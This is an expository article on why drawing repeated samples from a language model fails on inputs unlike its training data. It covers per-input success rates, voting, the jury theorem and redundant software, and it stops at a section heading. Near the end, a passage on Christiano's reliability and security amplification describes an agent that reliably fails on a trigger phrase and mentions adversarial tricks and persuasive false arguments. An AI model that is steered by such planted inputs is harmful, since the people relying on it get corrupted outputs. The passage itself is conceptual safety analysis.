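# Why sampling a model again fails on inputs unlike its training data

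## Resampling and what counts as out of distribution

Given an input, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the output is complete. The model thus defines a probability distribution over whole outputs for each input, and any answer a user reads is a single draw from it. Resampling means drawing several outputs from the same model on the same input to retry, vote, pick the best or check agreement. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) describes resampling as a standard way to raise the accuracy of language models and of agents built on them.

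Evidence that every attempt on an input failed does not show that they failed because the input was unlike the training data. A common objection to resampling combines these two claims. It holds that resampling fails where help is most needed, because all the attempts share a weakness that makes them fail together on inputs unlike the training data.

### What a second draw changes

Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The model gives every candidate token a raw score z, and the software converts these scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. The top-scoring token is almost always chosen when T is near zero, and the candidates become nearly equally likely when T is high. Changing T does not change the candidates' ranking or the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. A higher temperature can bring up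 an answer that already had some probability, but it cannot supply a fact or method that training left out. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, varied the temperature from 0.00001 to 10 for models they had trained on letter puzzles. The results hardly changed up to a temperature of 1, even on puzzles unlike the training set, and at the highest temperatures the output was close to random.

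*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two small examples of repeated sampling in which every attempt failed. DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January when asked three times for Kalai's birthday, which is in autumn. It answered 2 or 3 each time when asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The birthdays are scattered errors, where the wrong answers differ and their disagreement is a warning sign. The letter counts are close to concentrated errors, where the wrong answers agree and therefore look correct.

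Both examples depend on the per-input success rate θ, the probability that one attempt on a given input is correct at fixed model settings. Attempts on any one input are independent, but they share the same θ, which varies widely from input to input. Failures are therefore correlated, meaning that attempts on the same input fail together more often than the model's average error rate would predict. In Iyengar's figures, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, gets 27% of attempts right on MATH, a collection of competition problems. If every problem had that same success rate, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The measured rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

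### Four uses and what each one needs

The simplest use is to retry until a checker passes, a checker being anything that accepts or rejects an attempt, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a second model. This needs a θ above zero, so that a correct attempt turns up sooner or later, and a checker that lets it through after rejecting the wrong ones before it. Iyengar works out how the two needs interact. Let τ be the chance that the checker accepts a correct attempt and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. However many draws one makes, the probability of ending with a correct answer cannot exceed

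τθ / (τθ + f(1 − θ)),

which is the share of accepted attempts that are correct. Take a test suite that passes every correct program and 5% of the wrong ones. With θ at one half the ceiling is about 95%. With θ at 1% it is about 17%, and the retry loop hands over a wrong program five times out of six.

A low success rate makes correct attempts rare and the checker's verdict less reliable. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports this pattern for code with human-written tests. The model solves easy tasks within a few attempts, and the harder tasks that remain produce more wrong programs that pass the tests. If these false passes are penalized, further attempts help less and less, and eventually make the overall result worse. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early large study of repeated sampling, warns that software tests can also reject correct programs, so a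 model may be recorded as failing every attempt when some succeeded.

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, returns the answer that appears most often among the attempts. It needs no checker, but it works only if the correct answer is the one the model gives most often to that input, even if that is less than half the time. With θ at 0.3, the vote succeeds if the errors are spread over many different answers and fails if 40% of the draws land on one particular mistake. *Large Language Monkeys*, with 10,000 attempts per problem, found many mathematics problems whose correct answer appears only rarely among the samples, and voting misses those. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, Iyengar reports that voting accuracy stays near 43% while coverage, the share of problems on which at least one attempt is correct, reaches 98%.

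In best-of-n selection, a scoring model grades n attempts and the system returns the one with the top grade. This succeeds only if at least one attempt is correct and outscores every wrong one. As n grows, only the highest scores matter, so a scoring model that is good on average can still fail because it gives a few wrong answers very high scores. Judges also share mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on a 500-problem version of MATH were accepted by at least six of eight language model judges.

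The last use treats agreement as a sign of confidence. The user trusts an answer if all ten draws give it, and looks elsewhere if the draws all differ. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, state the assumption that diverse samples mark a question the model will probably answer badly. They note that this assumption fails for requests such as "Tell me a joke", where variety is desirable, and that methods of this kind can multiply the computation a query needs by 2 to 20 or more. For questions with one right answer, the method works only when the wrong answers differ from draw to draw, so it would have caught the birthday errors but done much worse on the letter counts.

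### A weak claim and a strong one

The claim that resampling fails on unfamiliar inputs can mean that drawing more samples helps less than it does on familiar inputs (the weak form) or that it does not help at all (the strong form).

Whether resampling helps less on unfamiliar inputs depends on how help is measured. With a perfect checker, ten tries raise the success rate on an input with θ = 0.05 to about 40%, while an input with θ = 0.95 can gain at most five points, so the harder input gains more. The more sensible measure is the share of inputs that later draws get right after the first attempt has failed, which is smaller for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones.

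The strong form is much easier to refute. With a perfect checker, it holds only if θ is zero or too small for any practical number of draws to produce a correct answer, and a single correct attempt in ten thousand refutes the literal version for that input. With voting, it holds for any input whose most likely answer is wrong, even at θ = 0.3, because extra votes only make the wrong result more certain. The same set of draws can therefore support the strong form for voting and refute it for retrying. The MATH figures do roughly that for problems where correct answers are rare, though they don't indicate that those problems were unfamiliar to the model.

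### Kinds of shift

An input is out of distribution (OOD) when the process that produced the training data would rarely or never have produced it, so being OOD is a matter of degree. An input is unfamiliar when it calls for knowledge or skills that the training data covers poorly. The two usually occur together, but a question about an obscure person's birthday has an ordinary form and is unfamiliar only because the training data lacks the fact.

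Statisticians compare whole distributions. Yang and colleagues define a distribution shift as any case where the training and test distributions differ. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of 449 papers on language processing, classifies these shifts by splitting the joint probability of an input x and its correct output y into two factors, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x), either of which can change.

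In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not, so the inputs look different but the right answers stay the same. Typos are an example, because a misspelt question usually has the same answer as the original. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, put single-character typos into 5% of the words in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano, even though most of the last model's written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typo. Because the web contains so many typos, it is unclear how far outside the training data these questions lie. Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that true OOD data are hard to define for heavily pretrained models, and for a cleaner case they trained a small model on machine-written children's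 stories without typos. The MMLU figures are also plain accuracies, so they don't show whether sampling again would have corrected the answers that the typos made wrong.

Semantic shift introduces new categories. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of an image classifier that learned only cats and dogs and then receives an image of an aeroplane. It cannot label the image correctly because "aeroplane" is not one of its labels. The strong form is true for that classifier because θ is zero, and drawing more samples will not change it. A language model can spell out any answer, and the exponential formula above never yields an exact zero, although some software cuts off the least likely tokens. An unfamiliar input can make a language model's θ very low, but the argument that the classifier must fail does not apply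 to language models.

The term "label shift" has two meanings here. The 2022 review uses it for a change in p(y|x), where the same input now has a different right answer. Its example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. Yang and colleagues call a change in p(y|x) "concept shift" and reserve "label shift" for a change in how common each answer is.

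Semantic shifts also vary in distance from the training data. Yang and colleagues describe far cases, such as vehicles for a system that learned animals; near cases, such as an unseen breed of dog; and fine-grained cases, such as medical conditions that look alike. Near inputs can be at least as dangerous as far ones. An unseen breed resembles something the system has learned, so the system can easily give it a confident wrong label.

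The categories from image recognition fit language models loosely, and Zhao and colleagues propose a more natural set of shifts in task, length and format, which they define exactly using letter puzzles. One operation in the puzzles moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR, and another moves the first letter to the end, giving PPLEA. A task shift asks for an operation, or a combination of operations, that was absent from training. Zhao and colleagues grade these shifts by distance, from new combinations of operations that the model trained on separately to entirely new operations. A length shift gives five letters to a model that trained on four, or asks for three steps instead of two. A format shift inserts, deletes or replaces a symbol in the query. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, adds changes in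 the tool interface and the safety policy. It also warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data and still fail when the goal or a hidden assumption changes.

### Unfamiliar relative to which training

Developers pretrain modern models on an enormous body of text, then finetune them on a smaller set chosen for some purpose. An input can be unlike anything in one dataset but common in the other. For example, a model finetuned only on medical dialogues was still pretrained on plenty of text about tax law. A company's internal part numbers may appear only in the finetuning data.

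Whether an input is unfamiliar relative to pretraining or only to finetuning plausibly matters for resampling. If pretraining covered the skill, the correct answer may still have some probability, so extra draws could find it even when finetuning pulls the model towards another habit. If neither phase covered the skill, extra draws may rarely help. The letter puzzles show how easily the two kinds of unfamiliarity are confused. Besides training models from scratch, Zhao and colleagues finetuned two existing ones, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on puzzle data, so they knew exactly what was new relative to the finetuning set. But the thirteen-place rotation is a cipher that circulates widely online, and pretraining may well have included it, so their results on those two models concern unfamiliarity relative to finetuning.

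Researchers often don't check whether their test data is out of distribution. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* has a category called "assumed shift" for studies that assume it is without checking. Such studies are especially common when people test a pretrained model directly, and their share was growing in the years before 2022.

### Measuring the distance

Zhao and colleagues measure the distance between training and test distributions by total variation:

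TV(P, Q) = sup over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

The total variation between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of cases A. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The paper then proves that if the loss (the penalty for a bad output) lies between 0 and B, the expected test loss is at most the average training loss, plus 2B times the total variation, plus a sampling term that shrinks as the training set grows.

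The bound is correct, but it supports the claim less strongly than it may seem to. It is an upper limit, so a large distance allows failure but doesn't imply it. Once the total variation reaches one half, the bound exceeds the worst possible loss and rules nothing out. The bound is also hard to apply to resampling, which concerns one input at a time. The total variation between a single fixed input and a training distribution P is 1 minus the probability that P gives to exactly that input, which is close to 1 for nearly any sentence of ordinary length, even a common one. What matters is whether training contained similar inputs, and answering that requires a definition of similarity.

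A practical substitute is to train a classifier to tell training data from test data, using equal numbers of samples from each, and measure its accuracy on fresh samples. The best achievable accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, so 50% means no detectable difference and 100% means no overlap. Any real classifier gives only a lower estimate, and it can also pick up on differences that don't matter for the task. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) describes a classifier that assigns text to one of six sources in a single pretraining collection, among them Wikipedia, GitHub and arXiv, with 98.25% accuracy. A model trained on the whole collection has been trained on all six sources, so none of them is unfamiliar to it, even though the classifier separates them almost perfectly.

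Both measures require the training data, and for most leading models the developers do not disclose them. *AP-OOD* (2026), a paper on detecting unusual inputs, adds that the sheer breadth of the data makes it hard to find anything outside them, and that with several training phases it becomes ambiguous what "in distribution" even refers to. Researchers fall back on proxies:

- Overlap with open models. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that read images, estimates with 95% confidence that for at least 90% of open models the training data overlap with its unusual images by no more than 5%. It uses this as a premise when it turns to closed models, whose developers may have collected something quite different.
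- Presence scores. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) scores documents to estimate what a model met in pretraining. On a model known to have trained on the entire test collection once, the scores still ran in different ranges for different categories of text, so a low score need not mean absence.
- Free generation. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) lets a model write without a prompt and takes the mix of topics as a picture of its pretraining data. Compared with three open collections, the picture was most faithful for web text and least for books.

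Dates also help, because a model cannot have trained on events that happened after its training data was collected. Yang and colleagues mention a model from before 2023 that places the footballer Lionel Messi at Paris Saint-Germain after his move to Inter Miami. All of these proxies give researchers much less control than building the training set themselves.

### The danger of circularity

The model's own failures are another proxy, and they are always available. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines a model's scope as the inputs it gets right and treats everything else as out of scope. This is a sensible target for an engineer who wants to block bad outputs. But under this definition, the claim about resampling becomes "repeated attempts tend to fail on inputs where the model fails", which is true but uninformative.

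Some published definitions of "out of distribution" depend on the model as well as the data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a standard survey, gives an alternative definition that covers inputs to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls the term a misnomer for many uses, since it is generally unclear which distribution to check a sample against, and replaces it with a definition based on the model's performance. The objection is fair, but a definition based on performance can't be used to test whether unfamiliarity causes failure, because it already uses performance to decide which inputs count as out of distribution.

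The definition of "in distribution" can change which detector performs better. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compares two detectors on images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, by how many out-of-distribution images they fail to detect. With the same detectors and images, the older detector does 27.54% worse than the newer one when all the validation images count as in distribution, but 16.55% better when only the correctly classified ones count.

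In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues come close to defining novelty by the model's errors. They score task novelty by counting unseen letters, operations and combinations, and format novelty by how closely a prompt resembles the training prompts. Neither score depends on whether the model answers correctly. But they calculate their length score from the model's excess error at each length, so error rises with "length discrepancy" by definition. The experiments themselves avoid this circularity because the difference between four letters and five doesn't depend on the model's error.

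How test questions are selected can also make the reasoning circular, even if no one defines "out of distribution" by model failure. If researchers build a test set from questions that current models get wrong, continued failure on it is little evidence that the questions are novel. Selecting inputs by performance is harmless when researchers are studying a different outcome. For example, they can identify hard inputs by their low θ and then check whether the wrong answers agree.

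### Other reasons why every attempt can fail

Kalai and colleagues list distribution shift as one of several sources of error in language models. Their example of a shift is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which they suggest may be unlikely in training data. The other sources can also make a model fail repeatedly when resampled, even on inputs that look normal.

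Arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one that was missing from its training data. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for such facts, a pretrained model with well-calibrated probabilities should have an error rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least roughly 20% of all the birthdays wrong. This cause of error overlaps with unfamiliarity because the training data barely covers the answer, even though the question is ordinary.

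A model can also be a poor fit for the task. The clearest case is a trigram model, which picks each word from the previous two alone. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", it predicts the next word from "out of" both times, so it cannot match "her mind" to the first and "his mind" to the second. Averaged over the pair, it errs at least half the time, however often both sentences occurred in training. The letter-counting failure also seems to result from a poor fit. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly, so if the two models had similar training data, the data are probably not the main cause. Kalai and colleagues allow that distribution shift may play some part.

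A model can also fail on a familiar kind of input because the problem is computationally hard. A request to decrypt a well-encrypted message can be clear and familiar in form, but no feasible amount of computation will answer it. Failures caused by errors in the training data are almost the opposite of failures caused by unfamiliarity. The model repeats a popular misconception because it appeared so often in the training data, and the wrong attempts may well agree.

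Ambiguous questions are not on the list, but they can cause similar failures. If a question has two defensible readings and the answer key accepts only one, a model that favours the other will fail repeatedly. Li and colleagues make the related point that a classifier can be uncertain about an ambiguous input from its training distribution and confident about an input from outside it.

These causes are hard to separate after the fact. In Iyengar's data, the per-problem success rates of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B on MATH have a correlation of 0.80. The two models struggle with largely the same problems, which could mean that those problems are hard for any model of that size or that both training sets had the same gaps. A better comparison holds difficulty fixed and changes only what the model was trained on. The letter puzzles allow this because models trained on a given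 pair of operations carry it out without error. If a model that was never trained on that pair fails, the difficulty of the operations cannot explain the failure.

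## Theory: how a shared success rate limits repeated attempts

### Where the correlation comes from

People often explain the limits of resampling by saying that attempts by the same model are not independent. With the input and settings fixed this is wrong, because each draw uses fresh random numbers and has no effect on the next. (An agent that retries with its failed attempt still in the context is a different case, because the second attempt has a different input.)

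The correlation appears across inputs. Suppose an observer sees one attempt fail without knowing which input the model received. The input is now more likely to have a low θ, so the observer should raise their estimate of the chance that the next attempt fails too. If the observer already knew θ, the failure wouldn't change that estimate.

Confusing the two levels leads to wrong calculations. Nitarach's *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a report on a mathematics competition for AI systems, argues that a model given the same prompt makes the same systematic mistakes whatever the random seed. It calculates that eight attempts amount to only 2.6 effective votes if their errors have a correlation of 0.3. But that calculation applies to attempts pooled over many problems. On any one problem, the eight votes are independent draws, and they indicate the model's preferred answer as reliably as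 eight tosses indicate a coin's bias. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) distinguishes the two levels and estimates the correlation within a problem at about 0.0007, which is practically zero.

### Coverage and the naive formula

The chance that n attempts on one input all fail is (1 − θ)^n. Coverage, the share of inputs with at least one correct attempt, is therefore

coverage(n) = E[1 − (1 − θ)^n],

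where E stands for the average over inputs. The naive formula replaces each input's own rate with the average success rate s = E[θ], which gives 1 − (1 − s)^n.

The naive formula is too optimistic whenever θ varies, and two attempts are enough to show it. The average of (1 − θ)² equals (1 − s)² plus Var(θ), the variance of θ across inputs. The naive formula leaves out the variance, so it underestimates double failures by exactly that amount. For larger n the result follows from Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex (upward-curving) function is at least as large as the function of the average. Since (1 − θ)^n is convex in θ for n of 2 or more,

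E[(1 − θ)^n] ≥ (1 − s)^n,

with equality only if every input has the same θ. Bay and Yearick add that the gap can only widen if the rates spread out around the same average, with more very easy inputs and more very hard ones.

Coverage also has a ceiling, equal to 1 minus the share of inputs with θ = 0. As n grows, (1 − θ)^n shrinks to zero for every positive θ but stays at 1 when θ is zero. Language models rarely assign an exact zero, so in practice the ceiling is not sharply defined. Observing n straight failures shows only that θ is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 10,000 failures, that bound is 0.0003, which is compatible with θ = 0 but also with a success rate of about one in 5,000, if the run was a little unlucky.

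How quickly coverage rises depends on how many inputs have a θ close to zero. If every input had the same θ, each extra draw would cut the share of unsolved inputs by the same factor. Bay and Yearick analyze the case where θ follows a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β. A small α puts many inputs near zero. The share of unsolved inputs then falls much more slowly, roughly in proportion to n^(−α). At α = 0.5, halving the share takes four times as many draws, and at α = 0.25, sixteen times as many. Coverage can therefore keep rising slowly over thousands of draws even though no θ changes, because the later successes come from inputs with smaller and smaller rates.

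### Correlation and the effective number of samples

To get the correlation, score each attempt 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. Over randomly chosen inputs, the variance of one score is s(1 − s). Two attempts on the same input are both correct with probability E[θ²], so their covariance is E[θ²] − s², which is Var(θ). Dividing the covariance by the variance gives

ρ = Var(θ) / (s(1 − s)).

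This is 0 if all inputs have the same θ, and 1 if the model gets each input either always right or always wrong.

The correlation matters a great deal to anyone measuring a model's average accuracy. Suppose a researcher picks an input at random, makes n attempts and records the share that are correct. Adding up the n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, the variance of that share is s(1 − s)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. With n attempts on n different inputs it would be s(1 − s)/n. The repeated attempts are therefore worth only

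n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

attempts on separate inputs. This is the effective number of samples, and it never exceeds 1/ρ. Bay and Yearick take the formula from survey statistics, where interviewing everyone in one household reveals less about a country than interviewing the same number of strangers.

The effective number of samples applies to estimating average accuracy. It does not limit how often a retry succeeds or indicate which answer a vote will choose. Bay and Yearick stress that coverage depends on the whole distribution of θ, and that voting depends on which wrong answers the model gives.

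The formula does apply when the answers are numbers and the user averages them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses at quantities such as the number of piano tuners in a city. The errors of two draws from one model correlate at 0.906, so thirty draws are equivalent to about 1.1 independent draws. Averaging cancels the error that varies between draws but leaves the error they share, such as a tendency to put one particular quantity far too high.

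### A worked example

Let 90% of inputs be familiar, with θ = 0.95, and 10% unfamiliar, with θ = 0.02. The average success rate is 85.7%, so a single attempt fails 14.3% of the time. If errors were independent at that average rate, five attempts would all fail on 0.143^5 of inputs, or 0.006%. The real figure is

0.9 × 0.05^5 + 0.1 × 0.98^5 ≈ 0.09,

or about 9%, some 1,500 times as many. Almost all of these failures come from the unfamiliar inputs.

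With the same numbers, repeated failures are concentrated on unfamiliar inputs. Before any attempt, the chance of success is 85.7%. After one failure, the input is unfamiliar with probability 69%, and the next attempt succeeds 31% of the time. After two failures the chance of success is 4%, and after three it is 2%, hardly better than on an input known to be unfamiliar. The chance falls because unfamiliar inputs make up a growing share of those still unsolved, not because the model gets worse. A user who sees only the falling success rate could easily think that each failure had caused the next.

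Retrying still works, but it takes many attempts. At a 2% success rate, a hundred attempts on an unfamiliar input include at least one success with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. This helps only if a checker can find a correct attempt among roughly 98 wrong ones. The earlier test suite passes 5% of wrong programs, so only about 29% of the programs it accepts would be correct.

In this example ρ is about 0.64, so the effective number of samples can never exceed 1.6. Retrying more than once is still useful, because attempts after the second produce nearly all of the successes on unfamiliar inputs. We also can't tell from ρ whether retrying will eventually work. If 9.6% of inputs had θ = 0 and the rest had θ = 0.948, the average success rate and ρ would be the same to within rounding. But coverage after a hundred attempts would be 90.4% instead of 98.7%, and it would never rise further,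 because the worst inputs would have no chance of success instead of a small one.

### Why a vote settles on the modal answer

A vote depends on the probabilities of all the answers, correct and incorrect. For one input, let p(a) be the probability that the model gives answer a, and let a* be the modal answer, the most probable one, assuming no tie. Bay and Yearick's proof that the vote converges to a* uses the law of large numbers, by which the share of draws giving each answer approaches p(a) as the number of draws grows. Since a* has the largest probability, it eventually has the largest share and wins. The accuracy of the vote on that input therefore tends to 1 if a* is correct and to 0 if it is wrong. Even when a* is wrong, the chance that at least one draw is correct tends to 1 for any positive θ. Averaged over many inputs, voting accuracy approaches the share of inputs whose modal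 answer is correct.

*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) contains a version for a finite number of draws. Let γ be the modal answer's lead over the runner-up in probability, and let m be the number of possible answers. After n draws the vote returns the modal answer with probability at least

1 − (m − 1) exp(−nγ²/2).

To see why, compare the modal answer with one rival. Each draw counts +1 if it gives the modal answer, −1 if it gives the rival and 0 otherwise, so the expected count per draw is at least γ. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that a sum of independent bounded terms strays far from its expected value. Here it implies that the rival catches up with probability at most exp(−nγ²/2). Adding this over the m − 1 rivals gives the result. The bound is loose for small leads, but it shows that the lead controls how quickly the chance of a rival catching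 up falls as n grows. The proof does not depend on whether the modal answer is correct.

Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, describe voting as a "mode amplifier", in which agreement is evidence that the output is stable, not that it is correct. They also find that the best way to divide a fixed budget of draws among inputs is to give the most to those where the correct answer has a narrow lead. Extra votes change little where that lead is wide and cannot help where a wrong answer leads. The ideal form of this plan depends on which answers are correct, and a user without a checker doesn't know that.

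### Scattered and concentrated errors

In the earlier case of concentrated errors, θ is 0.3 and 40% of the draws land on one particular mistake. If the remaining 30% are spread thinly over other answers, a vote over 100 draws is right only about 11% of the time, and a vote over 500 draws is right less than 1% of the time. But ten draws contain at least one correct answer 97% of the time.

If θ stays at 0.3 but the errors are spread over seventy different answers, each with a probability of 1%, a vote over 100 draws is almost always right, because about thirty draws agree on the correct answer and no mistake is likely to come up more than a handful of times. This input has the same θ as the previous one, so the two count equally towards coverage and ρ, even though the vote is nearly always wrong on the previous input. The results differ only because the wrong answers are distributed differently.

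Samples can agree more on a wrong answer than on a right one. The most common answer makes up about 40% of the draws on the input with concentrated errors and about 30% on the input with scattered ones, so a user who trusts the answer with more agreement will pick the wrong one.

Errors cannot spread across many answers on a multiple-choice question, which may have only three wrong options. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared single answers with votes over 64 samples on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B, two small open models. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on the other questions were larger. A benchmark average can therefore hide losses on most questions.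 The questions were hard for both models, but the results do not show whether the material was missing from their training data.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The optimistic case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, in which a group votes between two options, one of them correct. If each member is right with the same probability p, greater than one half, and independently of the others, then the chance that the majority is right grows with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes) and approaches certainty. The limit follows from the law of large numbers, since the share of correct votes approaches p, which is more than half.

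The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why the independence assumption usually fails. Jurors who vote in secret do not influence one another, but they have heard the same witnesses, so if a convincing witness lied, many jurors will be wrong together. Dietrich and List's *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* gives a causal version of this objection. Condorcet's assumption requires that whether the defendant is guilty be the latest common cause of the votes, but real jurors also share the evidence, which comes later in the causal chain and can mislead them all.

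The theorem might be repaired by considering each body of evidence separately, since the jurors' votes may well be independent once the evidence is fixed. But the theorem then needs jurors to be right more than half the time on every possible body of evidence, including the misleading ones, which is implausible. The more shared causes one includes to secure independence, the harder it is to maintain that the jurors are always competent. According to the encyclopedia entry, even an enormous jury stays fallible under more realistic assumptions. As the jury grows, its accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence favours the truth, plus half the probability that the evidence is neutral.

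Repeated draws from a model are an extreme case of a jury with shared evidence, because every draw uses the same weights and the same prompt. The draws are exactly independent given the input, so whether a majority vote over many draws is right depends on competence, meaning whether the success rate θ exceeds one half. *Odds Law* (2026) gives the general proof for voters who are independent once a shared factor is fixed. As the number of votes grows, the share of correct votes approaches the success rate for that value of the factor, so the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that this rate is above one half.

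In the worked example, applying Condorcet's theorem to the average success rate of 85.7% gives a majority of five a 97.7% chance of being right, and larger groups a chance approaching 100%. The correct figure for five is 89.9%, and larger groups approach only 90%, the share of familiar inputs, so five attempts already bring nearly all the gain available. This assumes that the vote needs more than half of the attempts to be correct. Bay and Yearick note that the limit can be higher for a plurality vote, because when errors are scattered across different answers, the correct one can come first with well under half of the attempts.

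### The same mathematics in redundant software

Engineers of safety-critical software studied this problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system runs them all and returns the majority output. The idea came from hardware, where spare components that wear out independently make a machine far more reliable. Advocates of the method hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes.

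Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a NASA memorandum, showed that programs written independently do not necessarily fail independently. They imagined a large population of programs that teams might write, and defined a function giving the share that fail on each input x. They called this function the "intensity of coincident errors". Later writers, including Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) in *Modelling software design diversity*, call it the difficulty function. In the notation used for language models, the function is 1 − θ, so a difficult input is one with a low success rate.

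Two programs drawn independently from the population fail independently on any given input. On a randomly chosen input, however, the chance that both fail is

(average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the formula for double failures with an invented population of four programs and five possible inputs. A randomly chosen program fails on 0.58% of uses. If failures were independent, a pair would fail together on 0.0034% of uses, but the true figure is 0.37%, about 110 times higher. The pair is still better than a single program, but not by much.

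Eckhardt and Lee proved that failures are independent only if difficulty is the same for every input, apart from inputs that never occur in use. They compare this to tossing two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the condition is picked at random and both coins are tossed, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time rather than 25%. The coins don't affect each other, so the excess comes only from the shared condition. A low failure rate is also no evidence of independence, because a population of excellent programs can have strongly dependent failures if its few failures all fall on the same inputs.

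Even modest variation in difficulty between inputs can increase the number of versions a system needs. Eckhardt and Lee considered a population of programs that fail on average twice in ten thousand uses, where no input causes more than 10% of them to fail. Bringing the system's failure rate below one in a billion takes seventeen versions, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent. If more than half the population fails on some inputs, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong on those inputs, and the system's overall failure rate has a floor. In one of their examples, the system is most reliable with seven versions and gets worse with more. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how difficulty varies in practice and chose these distributions for illustration, but Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written programs and rejected the hypothesis of independent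 failure, as they recount in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Fixing the random seed, the numbers that determine every random choice, turns a language model into an ordinary program that maps each input to one output. Sampling again therefore means choosing another program from the population of all seeds. Software engineers have one advantage over someone resampling a model. Two teams may happen to write programs whose failures never overlap, and the engineers can keep that pair for years. Resampling offers no such pair to keep, because a correct answer on one input is no reason to expect the same seed to give a correct answer on the next.

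The difficulty function also depends on how the programs are produced. Littlewood and colleagues note that a different development process can make different inputs difficult. Likewise, θ depends on the model, prompt and settings, and changing any of these can raise or lower it. The limits derived here apply to repeated sampling with all three held fixed.

### Reliability amplification and security amplification

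In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished reliability amplification, which reduces the probability that a mostly well-behaved system fails, from security amplification, which reduces the prevalence of inputs on which that probability is unacceptably high. This distinction closely fits the θ model. He preferred to measure prevalence by how hard such inputs are to find, since an attacker may look for them.

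Paul Christiano's proposal for reliability amplification uses redundancy. Three copies of an agent discuss a decision, propose actions, and vote on them. If each copy independently goes wrong with a small probability ε, the probability that two or more go wrong is about 3ε², or 0.03% for ε = 1%. The remaining task is to ensure that two sound copies can outvote one bad copy.

The calculation requires ε to be small on every input, and Christiano's definition includes that condition. Voting over repeated draws is meant to amplify reliability, but it makes failure more likely on inputs where the system usually fails in the same way. Let f be the failure rate on one input, and suppose the copies that fail all back the same bad action. A majority of three then fails with probability 3f² − 2f³. At f = 10%, voting lowers the failure rate to 2.8%. At f = 60%, it raises the rate to 65%, and at f =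 98%, the failure rate on the unfamiliar inputs in the worked example, to 99.9%.

Even when failures are rare, redundancy helps only if good answers can be identified by their agreement. Christiano imagines a system that chooses at random among 99 good answers and one bad one, so each attempt has a 1% chance of failing. If there is no way to establish agreement among the good answers, the bad one can't be singled out, and extra copies can't reduce the error rate below 1%. Open-ended requests, such as writing an essay or a program, come close to this case because two correct attempts are rarely identical.

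Christiano's example for security amplification is an agent that fails whenever it reads a certain phrase. Every copy that reads the phrase fails, so consulting more copies doesn't help. He proposed splitting the message into pieces and having separate copies interpret each piece, so that no copy reads the whole phrase. Each copy then gets a new input, on which its success rate θ may be higher. Christiano later concluded that this technique could not work on its own, but its reasoning also applies to resampling. If θ is low because of something in the input, raising it requires changing the input or the system. The bad inputs he considers also include threats, tricks and persuasive but false arguments, so they need not be unlike the training data.

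### Why should unfamiliar inputs have a low success rate?

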